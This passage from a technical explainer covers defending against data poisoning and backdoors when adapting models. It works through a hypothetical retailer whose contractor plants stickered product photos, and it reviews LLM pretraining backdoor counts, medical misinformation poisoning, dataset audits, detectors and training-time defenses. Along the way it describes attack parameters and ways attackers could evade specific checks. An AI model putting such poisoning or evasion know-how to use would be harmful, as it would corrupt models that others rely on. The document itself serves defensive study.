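The table applies this to documents of 1,680 tokens, the average length in the gibberish experiments. The second row is the Swedish news collection that Borggren and colleagues used for continued pretraining, and the last row is a hypothetical collection for a very narrow field.

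| Corpus | Tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest corpus in the gibberish experiments | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |
| Swedish news | 8.5 billion | 0.005% | About 5,100 |
| The retailer's manuals and posts | 50 million | 0.84% | About 30 |
| A very narrow field | 10 million | 4.2% | About 6 |

The last column shows why a percentage is a poor safety limit. If an owner allows up to 0.1% of the text to come from unchecked sources, the largest corpus can take in more than 600 times the 250 documents that were enough for a backdoor, while the retailer's corpus can take in only 30 documents. The owner should also limit the number of documents from each source.

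A small corpus has advantages for the defender. An attacker who needs 250 documents has to supply almost 1% of the retailer's text, and somebody may notice. In a large web crawl, 250 documents would be very hard to spot, and outsiders can add text in many ways, including through the third-party content on other people's pages that *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines. But specialist text often comes from few suppliers, and one that makes hundreds of products could deliver 250 poisoned data sheets without seeming suspicious.

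Owners of small corpora may also train on them several times. Training on 50 poisoned documents five times exposes the model to 250 poisoned samples. Repetition strengthens learning, though perhaps less than new documents would. When Bordt and Pawelczyk put benchmark answers into the training text, four repetitions raised the model's score by about one point and 144 repetitions by 19 points. The retailer should count how many times each source will be used in training as well as how many files it contains.

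Whether the agent backdoor is feasible depends on whether the attacker needs a certain number of poisoned documents or a certain share of the corpus. If a 0.1% share is enough, the attack would be easy, since that is 50,000 tokens of the retailer's corpus, or about 250 of the short documents from that study. If the attacker needs the full 500,000 documents, the attack would be practically impossible, since they would come to 100 million tokens, twice the size of the whole corpus. The failures with 250 documents are only weak evidence against the share explanation, since all five happened in corpora of at least 15 billion tokens.

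Mixing in general text, as Borggren and colleagues did to stop their model from forgetting, probably wouldn't remove a backdoor. It lowers the share of poisoned text, but the model still trains on the same number of poisoned documents.

### Medical, legal and code corpora

The best-known example of poisoning with specialist falsehoods comes from medicine, though the poisoned dataset was not a specialist one. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues put false medical information into a popular dataset for training language models, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety website. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Harmful completions rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard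 benchmarks stayed the same.

False statements about one treatment compete only with other text about that treatment, and their share of that text could be far larger than this tiny overall share. The owner of a medical corpus therefore has reason to worry about rare diseases and new drugs, on which there is little accurate text to outweigh a few false articles. Another review, *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, describes expert screening of whole training datasets as impractical because they are so large. Experts could more feasibly screen the retailer's 50 million tokens, or at least the manuals for dangerous products.

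No published experiment seems to have varied the number of poisoned documents in continued pretraining on medical, legal or code corpora and measured the result. The closest medical work may be *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a case study on breast cancer. Hu and colleagues note a related gap: developers increasingly add a phase of high-quality text after the main pretraining, and nobody knows whether poison is more or less persistent there. Any estimate of how many poisoned documents are needed in a specialist corpus is therefore an extrapolation. Fewer might be enough because the text comes late in training and is repeated, but more might be needed because the learning rate is low and there are few training steps.

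The counts don't apply to label-free reinforcement learning either. In one version, a language model answers each question many times, and the training rewards whichever answer is most common. Test-time training can use the same reward on users' questions. A person who supplies only the questions doesn't write the training target, so this method is more like training an image model on pseudo-labels than training a language model on raw text.

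Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, trained French and English models that could help to fill the gap. The models have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters and were trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, into which the team deliberately mixed harmless poison. That is at least 80 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 in most of the gibberish experiments, and is closer to how companies train their models. The team has published the data and hundreds of intermediate copies of the models. Other researchers could train them further on legal or medical text and measure how much of the planted behavior remains, or add harmless poison to the new text and measure how many documents it takes to plant a behavior.

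## Auditing a dataset before adaptation

Human review is the natural defense against poisoned unlabeled data, but its basic problem, according to Carlini, is that reviewing every sample removes the labor savings that made unlabeled data attractive. Someone who looked closely at all 100,000 of the retailer's photos would find some of the attacks described so far, but could have labeled the photos in not much more time.

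He proposes asking people an easier question about fewer samples. Deciding whether a photo looks like a dog takes less effort than choosing among more than 100 breeds, and a reviewer without the medical training to read a scan can still remove pictures that aren't scans. If a reviewer needs 2 seconds to see whether a photo shows a household product and 10 seconds to pick one of 65 categories, reviewing the retailer's set takes 56 hours instead of 278. Reviewers answering the easier question would catch junk and crude double exposures, but they would accept every photo of a stickered kettle, because it does show a household product.

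Software therefore has to choose most of the data that people inspect. The checks below need only the files, the source model and public models, and are listed starting with those that need the fewest resources. The retailer should verify hashes and records of origin before starting, and leave methods that rely on a training run for later.

### Compare the sources

The retailer runs the source model on every photo and counts the predicted categories for each supplier. Extra kettle photos from the contractor would raise only the contractor's kettle count. Altered photos don't change the counts, so the retailer also has to compare the photos themselves, using measures such as color, sharpness and the source model's features.

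Honest suppliers' data differs on all of these measures. For example, a contractor with a studio takes brighter photos than customers in their kitchens. A better test is whether one category differs more than the rest. If the contractor's photos of toasters, lamps and heaters all differ from web photos by a similar amount, but its kettle photos differ by three times as much, an auditor should inspect the kettle photos.

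This check requires one pass of the model over the photos, which takes minutes on a graphics processor. It misses poison that a supplier spreads evenly over its categories, and poison that the contractor also uploads through customer accounts. It doesn't work on a dataset with only one supplier, because there is nothing to compare. The source model's mistakes also make the results less accurate, since it will count some kettles as vases.

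### Remove duplicates

Duplicating an image gives it extra weight in training. Carlini found that inserting the same poisoned image twice worked better than inserting it once, because the model trained on it twice as often.

Exact copies have the same hash and are easy to delete, but an attacker can avoid making them. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) attacked a collection of images that a model consults when answering questions. Deleting files with identical SHA-256 hashes reduced one attack to a single copy of its image but had no effect on another, which generated each image separately.

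Finding near copies requires comparing the images' content. *MONET* (2026) did this for a very large image collection in two stages. It first used perceptual hashes, which often miss copies that are flipped, cropped or shifted in color. It then used a copy-detection network that turns each image into 512 numbers, compared each image with its 64 nearest neighbors, and treated a similarity of 0.75 or more as a copy. The two stages removed 8.0% of the images, and a similar procedure in *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) removed about 20%. If the retailer loses 8,000 or even 20,000 photos at this step, that isn't in itself a sign of tampering.

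Near copies from different suppliers are worth inspecting before the retailer deletes any. If the contractor took a kettle photo from the web and pasted a sticker on it, subtracting one picture from the other leaves the sticker. The retailer should keep the copy from the supplier it trusts more, since a random choice could keep the stickered one. A set of 100,000 photos has about 5 billion pairs, which a graphics processor can compare in minutes. This step does not catch the same sticker on photos of 500 different kettles, because those photos are not near copies of each other.

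### Look for dense clusters and outliers

Each photo in Carlini's chain is a blend of the same two pictures, so among any three, the middle one is an exact mixture of the other two. Ordinary photos almost never have this property. A test that checked randomly chosen photos for this property found the blends in under ten minutes on a graphics processor. The test can't find a chain made with an image generator, because those pictures change shape gradually and aren't mixtures of one another.

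His second check looks for any group of very similar images. It begins with each image in its own cluster, repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, and stops when the smallest distance between clusters passes a threshold. The blends ended up in one cluster, and removing the largest cluster prevented the attack completely. But the check measured distance pixel by pixel, and shifting an image slightly to one side changes most of its pixels. Carlini expects that an attacker who shifted the images a little or varied their colors would evade the check.

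Poison can also look isolated instead of dense, depending on how much of it there is. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, measured isolation with several standard scores. One of them is

$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

where $d_k(q)$ is the distance from photo $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbor, and the sum covers its $k$ nearest neighbors $o$. If a photo's distance is 0.6 and each neighbor's is 0.2, the score is 3, so the photo is in a much emptier area than its neighbors are.

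Among all 100,000 photos, a photo of a stickered kettle could have hundreds of others like it nearby and look normal. Huang and colleagues avoid this by scoring photos within random batches of 1,024. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a batch contains about five photos of stickered kettles. With $k = 16$, the sixteenth-nearest neighbor of each one is therefore almost always an ordinary photo, and the distance to it stays large.

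In every attack Huang and colleagues tried on one type of network, a poisoned image scored higher than a clean one at least 97% of the time. With another type, the figure fell to 71% for the attack most like the contractor's, in which the trigger appeared only on images that already had the right caption. Scoring about 2.3 million images took 15 minutes on four large graphics processors. However, the features came from a CLIP model that had learned the trigger, because Huang and colleagues had trained it on the suspect data. That training took about 100 processor hours. The retailer can calculate the same score from a public model's features, but a public model may give a stickered kettle features similar to those of other kettles, and nobody has shown that the score still works in that case.

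Methods that divide data into groups can fail if they assume that the poisoned group is smaller. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) tested a method that splits each category in two and flags the smaller part if it makes up at most 35% of the category. When Tamang poisoned a tenth of CIFAR-10 and gave all the poisoned images the same false label, they made up half of that label's category, and the method flagged nothing in any of five runs. The backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. On clean data, the method flagged about 3% of the images in two of the five runs.

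Tamang's method used labels and a trained model, so the retailer shouldn't expect the same rates, but it should take the assumption seriously. The contractor's 500 stickered photos are 32% of the kettles, just under the limit. If the contractor put stickers on all 920 of its kettles, the ordinary ones would be the smaller group, and an auditor who always deleted the smaller group would delete the ordinary kettles instead.

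An auditor should compare new photos with one another rather than with the old catalog pictures. Most of the new photos look unusual next to the catalog, which is why the retailer needs to adapt the model.

### Search for repeated patterns

The photos of stickered kettles share one small region. To find it, the retailer can cut each photo into overlapping squares, describe each square with a public model's features, and look for near-identical squares in otherwise different photos. A yellow patch that appears in 32% of kettle photos and 1% of all other photos would be worth investigating. This search takes many times longer than comparing whole photos, because each photo produces dozens of squares.

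A pattern that covers the whole photo, like the blended cartoon that Sheng and colleagues used, needs a different search. Averaging many photos blurs the objects but preserves anything that stays in the same place. Suppose the cartoon's light and dark areas differ by 100 brightness levels out of 255, and the contractor blends it into 500 of its 920 kettle photos at 20% strength. This adds a difference of 20 levels to each altered photo and about 11 to the average of all 920. If an ordinary pixel varies by 60 levels from photo to photo, chance variation in the average is only $60/\sqrt{920}$, or about 2 levels. The typical shape of a kettle also shows up in the average, but the retailer can correct for it by subtracting an average of kettle photos from the web. The calculation takes minutes, but it fails if the attacker moves the pattern around or uses a different one in each photo.

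Either search will also find patterns that nobody planted. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, no method can tell a trigger from a natural feature. They added realistic hats to photos of cats, left the labels correct, and got a classifier that tended to label other things in hats as cats. Similar patterns can arise without any change to the training data. In ordinary ImageNet models, adding a tennis ball to a photo can produce the answer "tennis ball", and another team found that antlers make CIFAR-10 models more likely to answer "deer".

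The retailer will therefore find brand logos and energy labels along with any stickers. It can't always tell whether an attacker planted them, and it may not need to. When Huang and colleagues checked their highest-scoring images by hand, they found 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake in the web dataset CC3M, all with the same caption. They had no evidence of an attacker. But when they reconstructed the pattern that a public model had learned from such pictures and added it to other photos, it controlled the model's answer 98.9% of the time. An ordinary yellow price sticker that appears only on kettles could likewise let a recalled heater pass as a kettle, so the retailer can drop some of those photos even without evidence of an attack.

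### Run trained detectors

The previous checks look for something unusual. A trained detector instead learns from examples of clean and altered images. In Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, the detector is meant for exactly this stage, before anyone trains on the new data. Gupta and Passerone call it the Poisoned Data Detector. It works in two steps:

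1. ImageBind, a public model with 1.2 billion parameters, turns each image into a list of numbers.
2. A standard classifier decides from those numbers whether the image is normal or altered.

One experiment compared four kinds of classifier, each trained on between 100 and 500 images from a set of 500 normal and 500 altered ones. The altered images were made with PGD, which repeatedly adjusts pixels in whatever direction most increases a model's error. These changes cut the accuracy of ConvNeXt, a modern image network, from 99.57% to 8.45%. One of the classifiers, a support vector machine, made no mistakes on the rest of the 1,000 images.

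The larger evaluation used 176,200 images. It included 26,000 pictures of objects and 150,000 pictures of faces from two other collections, half of them normal and half altered with PGD. The support vector machine again did best. The remaining 200 images were altered with two attacks that were not in the training examples, 100 with each. The detectors did well on FGSM, a simpler relative of PGD, and less well on the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools a model.

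"Poisoned" is misleading here. PGD, FGSM and Carlini-Wagner are ways to fool a trained model, and Gupta and Passerone never trained a model on the altered images to test whether the images did any harm. Their detector might recognize the computed perturbation that Sheng and colleagues used as a trigger, since that is also a pattern of small pixel changes, but there is little reason to expect it to recognize a trigger like a yellow sticker.

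SAGE, the method from Han and colleagues, starts with a few images that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. A network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, turns every image into features, and SAGE estimates the probability that image $i$ is poisoned as

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and verified image $j$, $g_j$ is 1 if image $j$ is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and $\tau$ controls how much extra weight the most similar images get. SAGE removes an image if the result is at least 0.5. On CIFAR-10 it used 20 verified clean images, two from each category, and two verified poisoned ones. If $\tau$ is 13 and an image is equally similar to all the clean examples, SAGE removes it only if it is at least about 0.18 more similar to the poisoned ones.

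Han and colleagues tested SAGE against seven attacks that leave labels correct. Three of them aim at one chosen image. On CIFAR-10, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in these attacks and cut the success rate from as much as 100% to at most 5%. It removed 1.5% to 2.0% of the dataset, and between a third and a half of the removed images were clean. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images but still cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

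Its results against the four backdoor attacks were weaker.

| Backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 | Success without a defense | Success after SAGE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% |

The blended trigger survived best, which makes the attacks by Sheng and colleagues more concerning. The models in these tests trained on true labels, so the effect of the remaining poison on pseudo-labels is unknown.

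Training SAGE's feature network took about 30 minutes, and checking 50,000 images took 4 minutes. Verification takes more effort. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, an expert would have to examine about 400 photos on average to find two poisoned ones, and would have to recognize both. If the retailer has no confirmed poison, it can make some by putting stickers on its own photos, but then it has to guess what the attacker did.

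The next table compares the two methods on the points that matter most to the retailer.

| Question | Poisoned Data Detector | SAGE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have its developers tested it on attacks it had no examples of? | Yes, on 100 images from each of two attacks, with mixed results | No, the verified poison always came from the attack it had to find |
| Does it need labels or trusted samples? | No category labels, but at least 100 images known to be normal or altered | A few verified images of both kinds, with clean ones from every category |
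| Would a real change of domain trigger it? | Perhaps not, since a detector trained on objects also worked on faces, but nobody has tested a retailer's kind of change | Unknown outside standard photo collections, though taking the clean examples from the new data should help |

Stronger results exist for labeled data. The detector in *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) caught over 99.5% of poisoned images on average across up to twelve attacks, but it needs a label for every image, 30 clean examples per category and a model already trained on the suspect data.

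A detector that learns from trusted examples can fail if even one of them is poisoned. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested a detector that learned from 100 images. It caught 99.95% of the poison when all 100 were clean, but only 3.11% when one was poisoned. If the retailer picked 100 photos at random from a set with 0.5% poison and assumed they were clean, there would be a 39% chance that at least one wasn't. Having its own staff take 100 photos would be better.

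### Have people review what was flagged

Human review comes last because it costs the most, and it is less reliable than owners expect. In the study of 48 professional annotators mentioned earlier, Zeng and colleagues gave each person 1,000 small labeled images, 10% of them poisoned. The annotators caught about 92% of the images with a false label, but unlabeled data has no labels to check. They missed over 86% of the poisoned images where only the picture had changed. That is barely better than chance, because they also flagged 9.13% of the clean images. A sticker on a full-size photo should be easier to see, but the study leaves the effect of image resolution to future work.

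These misses make random sampling less efficient than it looks. The middle column of the table gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned photo, calculated the same way as for the contractor's original files. The last column gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance that a reviewer recognizes at least one, if reviewers recognize 14% of the poisoned photos they see.

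| Poisoning rate | Photos needed to include one | Photos needed to recognize one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 21,400 |
| 0.5% | About 600 | About 4,300 |
| 1.5% | About 200 | About 1,400 |

If 0.1% of the photos are poisoned, a sample of 3,000 contains three poisoned photos on average. Reviewers like those in the study would probably miss all three and flag about 270 clean ones.

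Sampling by supplier and category is more efficient. If the contractor hid 100 poisoned photos among its 920 kettle photos, a random sample of 27 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The retailer doesn't know that kettles are the target, but it can sample 27 contractor photos from each of the 65 categories, for a total of only 1,755. This depends on the source model sorting the photos into roughly the right categories, and on the attacker concentrating on one category, as a backdoor usually requires.

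A detector narrows the search further. Suppose it catches 95% of poisoned photos and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If 100 of 100,000 photos are poisoned, it catches 95, misses 5, and also flags 999 clean ones. The retailer then has about 1,094 flagged photos, of which fewer than one in eleven is poisoned.

The number of flagged photos is very weak evidence of whether a dataset has been tampered with. A clean dataset of 100,000 photos would produce 1,000 flagged photos at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 1,100 at a rate of 1.1%. Someone has to look at what the flagged photos have in common.

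Reviewers could also put poisoned photos back into the dataset. If they recognized only 14% of the poisoned photos and restored every flagged photo that looked fine, they would put back about 82 of the 95. It is usually better to leave out a flagged photo even if it looks fine, since the 1,094 flagged photos are only 1.1% of the set. Reviewers are more useful for spotting patterns across the flagged photos, such as 40 kettles with the same sticker, which they could easily miss when looking at one photo at a time.

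### How to judge an audit report

Suppose an outside firm audits the retailer's photos and reports that it reviewed 3,000 of them, ran a detector with a 95% detection rate, removed 1,094 photos and found the dataset clean.

The retailer should first ask how the firm chose the 3,000. A simple random sample would contain only about 28 of the contractor's kettles and 5 of the customers'. If the firm drew the sample after removing duplicates and outliers, the retailer can't use it to tell what was in the original set. If the firm sampled only the web photos, the retailer learns nothing about the contractor, the supplier with the most opportunity.

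A detection rate applies only to the attacks on which it was measured. *Checkerboard* (2026) introduces a new kind of trigger, and one existing detector caught only 49.05% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10 while flagging 13.86% of the clean ones. At those rates, the retailer would have to review almost 13,900 photos to find 49 of the 100 poisoned ones. The audit report should state the assumption its detector depends on, for example that poisoned photos form a separate group or that the trigger is small.

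The false-alarm rate needs the same scrutiny, because a detector may flag harmless photos of real kitchens as poison. *USAD* (2026) provides a good example of such a test, although it concerns inputs that fool finished models rather than poison. It ran two versions of a detector on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of unaltered photos in the same categories as CIFAR-10. Both raised false alarms on fewer than 10% of the harmless batches and caught every attacked one. The retailer could run a similar test by having staff photograph a few hundred products in ordinary homes and asking the firm how many of the photos its detector flags.

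Which images a defense removes matters as much as how many. In a comparison by Han and colleagues, the defenses SAGE and EPIC both held one attack to a 5% success rate, but SAGE removed about 900 of 50,000 images and EPIC removed about 20,200. Removal can also affect some groups more than others. When the clean examples given to SAGE didn't cover the categories evenly, it removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200.

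The retailer should therefore ask for counts by supplier and category before and after the audit. If 300 of the 1,094 removed photos showed kettles, the audit removed a fifth of the kettle photos. If most of those 300 showed steel kettles, the adapted model could be worse at recognizing steel kettles, just as if a supplier had withheld the photos. Losing nearly all of the customer photos would be serious too, because they may be the best record of how products look in use. The firm should keep the removed photos and record a reason for each, so that the retailer can put a group back.

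Finally, the retailer can measure directly how well the audit works. Before handing over the data, it secretly adds 100 stickered photos of its own. Afterward, it counts how many the firm found and removes the rest. The result applies only to that kind of trigger, but it lets the retailer estimate how many stickered photos could remain in a dataset the firm calls clean. If the reviewers of the 3,000 photos recognized 90% of the stickers they saw and found none besides the retailer's own, the full set probably contains no more than about 110 others. If they recognized only 14%, it could contain about 710, which is more than the 500 the contractor needed.

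## Safeguards during adaptation and tests before release

Even a careful audit could leave enough stickered photos in the retailer's set to plant a backdoor. But the retailer can gather new evidence by recording how the model responds to each photo during adaptation, and can test the finished model afterward.

### Photos whose predictions change together

One of Carlini's defenses against his chain attack uses the timing of changes in the model's predictions during training. The attack spreads a wrong label from one blended image to the next, so the prediction for each blend changes shortly after its neighbor's. Many images influence the prediction for an ordinary image at once, so it doesn't closely follow the prediction for any one of them.

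The owner records the model's prediction for every unlabeled photo after each pass through the data. The following numbers are invented.

| Photo | Probability of "kettle" after passes 1 to 5 | Changes between passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A blend | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | +0.4, +0.4, 0, 0 |
| The next blend | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | 0, +0.4, +0.4, 0 |
| An ordinary kettle | 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 | +0.2, +0.1, +0.4, +0.1 |

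Write $f_k(u)$ for the prediction for photo $u$ after pass $k$, and $\Delta_k(u)$ for its change between passes $k$ and $k+1$. With $K$ passes, the score for a pair of photos is

$$\text{score}(u,v) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-2} \|\Delta_k(u) - \Delta_{k+1}(v)\|^2 + \|f_{K-1}(u) - f_K(v)\|^2$$

A low score means that the model's prediction for $v$ changed in the same way as its prediction for $u$ had one pass earlier. If we count only the probability of "kettle", the pair of blends scores 0, while the first blend paired with the ordinary kettle scores 0.10. For each photo, Carlini averages the scores of its five closest matches. Using two to ten matches works about as well.

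The method separated clean and poisoned images perfectly in every task tested. In a typical run on CIFAR-10, clean images scored about 0.02 on average, and every poisoned image scored below 0.0002. When the attack failed, the method still found all the poisoned images but also flagged 0.1% of the clean ones. The clean images closest to being flagged were near-duplicates, which, like poisoned images, mainly influence each other, so it makes sense to remove duplicates first.

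The defense doubles the training time, because the owner trains the model once to find the poisoned examples and again without them. Carlini also warns that future attacks will probably defeat the defense.

It may not suit model adaptation either. In Carlini's experiments, the model's predictions for the unlabeled images started out uncertain, so every image had a history of changes to compare. But a source model already recognizes many kettles confidently. Two ordinary photos whose predictions stay at 0.95 throughout would score 0, just like two linked blends. The retailer could ignore photos whose predictions hardly changed, but many stickered kettles would be among them.

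Shejwalkar and colleagues tried Anti-Backdoor Learning, a defense that uses a simpler signal, the size of the training loss, to tell poisoned samples from clean ones. It failed against their attack because the losses on unlabeled poisoned and clean images were very similar.

### DiffAdapt: adapt, add noise, adapt again

Sheng and colleagues designed DiffAdapt against their own attack, in which a data supplier puts a trigger on images of one category. A stickered kettle has both a kettle's shape and the sticker in its favor, so a little noise should barely change the backdoored model's prediction. The method works as follows:

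1. Adapt the source model on all the photos with SHOT or NRC. The resulting model $f$ may contain a backdoor.
2. Add random noise $\epsilon$ to a copy of each photo $x$ and measure how far the prediction moves:

$$\delta(x) = \|f(x+\epsilon) - f(x)\|$$

3. Average these distances over all $N_c$ photos with the same pseudo-label $c$, and give each of those photos the average as its weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{x' \text{ labeled } c} \delta(x')$$

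4. Adapt again, multiplying each photo's loss by its weight.

Suppose noise moves the prediction by 0.05 for a stickered kettle and by 0.35 for any other photo. If every kettle had a sticker, kettles would get a weight of 0.05 and heaters 0.35, so each kettle would count a seventh as much as a heater. But the contractor can alter only 500 of the 1,540 kettles, so the kettles' average is 0.25 and each kettle counts 72% as much as a heater. Stickered and ordinary kettles get the same weight, so the second run doesn't favor the ordinary ones. The weights are averaged because a few very noise-sensitive photos could otherwise dominate the training.

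All these weights are well below 1, and the paper doesn't describe scaling them back up. The second run may therefore change the model less, which could by itself weaken a backdoor. The paper doesn't include a run with the same small weight for every photo, which would have shown how large this effect is.

The table gives attack success rates on Office-Home. CLP and Fine-Pruning, explained below, remove parts of the network.

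| Method and trigger | No defense | CLP | Fine-Pruning | DiffAdapt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHOT, perturbation | 75.8% | 52.0% | 38.2% | 2.6% |
| SHOT, blended | 80.8% | 76.1% | 63.3% | 69.6% |
| NRC, perturbation | 48.6% | 26.2% | 16.4% | 1.7% |
| NRC, blended | 86.9% | 81.5% | 67.4% | 66.6% |

DiffAdapt nearly eliminates the computed perturbation's effect. It also cut the success rate of the stronger version, in which the attacker chooses images by guessed labels, from 90.7% to 7.1%. It does little against the blended cartoon, and with SHOT it does worse than Fine-Pruning. In the tasks most like the retailer's, which start from product shots, the blended cartoon's success rate with SHOT fell only from 62.5% to 60.6%.

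The defense worked better against the blended trigger in other tests. The attack's success rate fell from 45.2% to 19.3% with SHOT on miniDomainNet, and from 87.9% to 37.9% on Office-Home with a larger network, ResNet-101. Sheng and colleagues don't explain why the benefit varies so much.

On Office-Home with SHOT, the source model is 59.0% accurate on clean images. Normal adaptation raises this to 70.4%, and adaptation with the defense raises it to about 68%. The defense lowers accuracy by 2 to 3 points but keeps most of the gain from adaptation, and it doubles the computation.

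Sheng and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about DiffAdapt. Such an attacker could try a faint trigger that noise easily hides, which would raise the weights of the poisoned photos. The retailer can reasonably use DiffAdapt, but has little reason to rely on it against a sticker.

### Pruning a finished model

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) observe in *Fine-Pruning* that a backdoor often uses neurons that clean inputs leave inactive. They run clean images through the model, record each neuron's average output, and remove the least active neurons first. They stop once accuracy on clean images has fallen by more than a set amount, 4% in their tests. This pruning cut a backdoor's success rate from 99% to 0% in a face recognizer, from 77% to 13% in a speech recognizer and from 98% to 35% in a traffic-sign detector.

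They then built an attack that evades pruning by making the same neurons handle both clean inputs and the trigger. They countered it by adding a little training on clean labeled data after pruning. The retailer's contractor can't use this attack because it doesn't control the training run, but the retailer has little of the clean labeled data that the full defense requires.

Sheng and colleagues seem to have tested a different method under the same name. They describe it as removing neurons with high average activation, the reverse of the original order, and as needing no labeled clean samples. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the original method. In the blended-trigger test with SHOT, their version also reduced clean accuracy by almost 5 points.

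CLP needs no data at all. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, reason that a small trigger can flip an answer only if some channel (one of the parallel filters in a layer) reacts unusually strongly to small changes in the input. They calculate a limit on each channel's sensitivity from its weights and remove any channel above

$$\text{mean} + u \times \text{standard deviation}$$

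within its layer, usually with $u = 3$. If the average in a layer is 1.0 and the standard deviation 0.2, a channel at 1.9 goes and one at 1.5 stays.

On CIFAR-10, CLP cut the average success rate of seven attacks from 98.7% to 2.8%. It took under 3 seconds on an ordinary processor and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. But on Office-Home the blended trigger still succeeded 76.1% of the time after CLP, and on miniDomainNet with SHOT its success rate rose from 45.2% to 48.0%. The CIFAR-10 models had learned their backdoors from labeled data, and six of the seven attacks gave the poisoned images false labels. Adaptation changes an existing network less, so perhaps no single channel stands out afterward.

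### Using a few trusted labels in training

An owner who can label a few hundred photos can turn adaptation into semi-supervised learning and use Wang and colleagues' Backdoor Invalidator defense, which changes training in three ways. It blurs images to remove fine repetitive patterns. Early in training, it teaches the model which categories an unlabeled image does *not* belong to, which makes it harder for the model to link a trigger to one category. Later, it blends confidently classified unlabeled images with clean labeled ones from various categories, so any trigger appears alongside many different labels. The labeled image gets at least half the weight in each blend.

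The blur and the "not this category" training stopped most attacks by themselves but reduced accuracy on clean inputs, and the blending restored it. A large yellow sticker would survive the blur, so the retailer would depend on the other two measures. Nobody seems to have tested the combination on a model that starts from a source model.

### Backdoors in self-supervised encoders

A self-supervised encoder outputs features instead of categories, so its owner can't simply look for wrong labels. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) trains an image generator to reconstruct a picture from the features. If a trigger makes the encoder give a photo of a heater the features of a kettle, the generator produces a kettle, and the mismatch with the original photo exposes the attack. Features don't preserve exact pixels, so a separate public model compares what the two pictures show.

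The method needs a public image generator, that comparison model and a large collection of public images, but no labels and no knowledge of the attack. Across seven attacks, it caught between 75.5% and 98.0% of triggered images, and at least 77% of the images it flagged contained a trigger.

Cleaning a training set with only 1% poison was harder, even though the defense could remove up to 10% of the images. For the attack by Saha and colleagues, it found 43.8% of the poison and reduced the attack's success rate only from 51.2% to 49.1%. An extra classifier trained with 10,000 clean images raised detection to 99.8% and cut the success rate to 0.1%. Without that classifier, the mismatch test is weak against this attack because Saha and colleagues put their trigger on images that really belong to the target category. A stickered kettle has a kettle's features, so the generator draws a kettle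 and the test finds no mismatch. The method would probably be more useful to the retailer once the model is in service, when somebody submits an image of a stickered heater.

Chen and colleagues tested attackers who know the defense. When an attacker altered images to make the reconstruction look consistent, the chance that a triggered image ranked as more suspicious than a clean one fell to 78%. Adding random noise to the images before the test raised that chance to 90%.

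### Models that receive new data every month

If the retailer adapts its model every month, each delivery gives an attacker another chance to poison the model. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) studies which attacks a defender can withstand when a model learns from a long series of datasets. It considers attackers who want to ruin the model's accuracy, and defenses that limit how much each update can change the model.

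Provably, no such defense can guarantee convergence to the right model in general if an attacker poisons a fixed share of the datasets and shifts their data in a consistent direction. The defender can't distinguish this shift from a real change in conditions. A contractor who doctors every monthly delivery is roughly this kind of attacker. A defense can, however, handle limited random disturbance in every dataset by making the model less sensitive to the features the disturbance affects most.

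Defenders can also manage rare attacks, even very large ones. Hu and Duan compare the model's last two updates, remove the influence of everything before them, and calculate a score that jumps when the dataset used for either update is poisoned. The score doesn't show which dataset is poisoned, so the defender discards both updates and restores the model that preceded them. With $K$ poisoned datasets out of $T$, the bound on the remaining error grows in proportion to $K^2/T$. For 100 datasets, the bound is therefore 25 times as large when ten are poisoned as when two are.

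In a test on CIFAR-100 with 10 of 100 datasets poisoned, the score exposed every attack, while the model's accuracy stayed "deceptively stable under attack". The method requires labeled data for each update and copies of the last three models. The proofs cover linear regression with falsified answers, so they don't carry over directly to SHOT. Saving several past models takes little storage, though, and discarding two months' updates is a sensible response when the retailer can't tell which month's update went wrong.

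The table lists what an owner needs for each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Data and access required |
| --- | --- |
| Carlini's timing method | Predictions for every unlabeled photo after each pass |
| DiffAdapt | Source model and the unlabeled photos |
| CLP | The model's weights |
| Fine-Pruning, original version | Clean labeled data |
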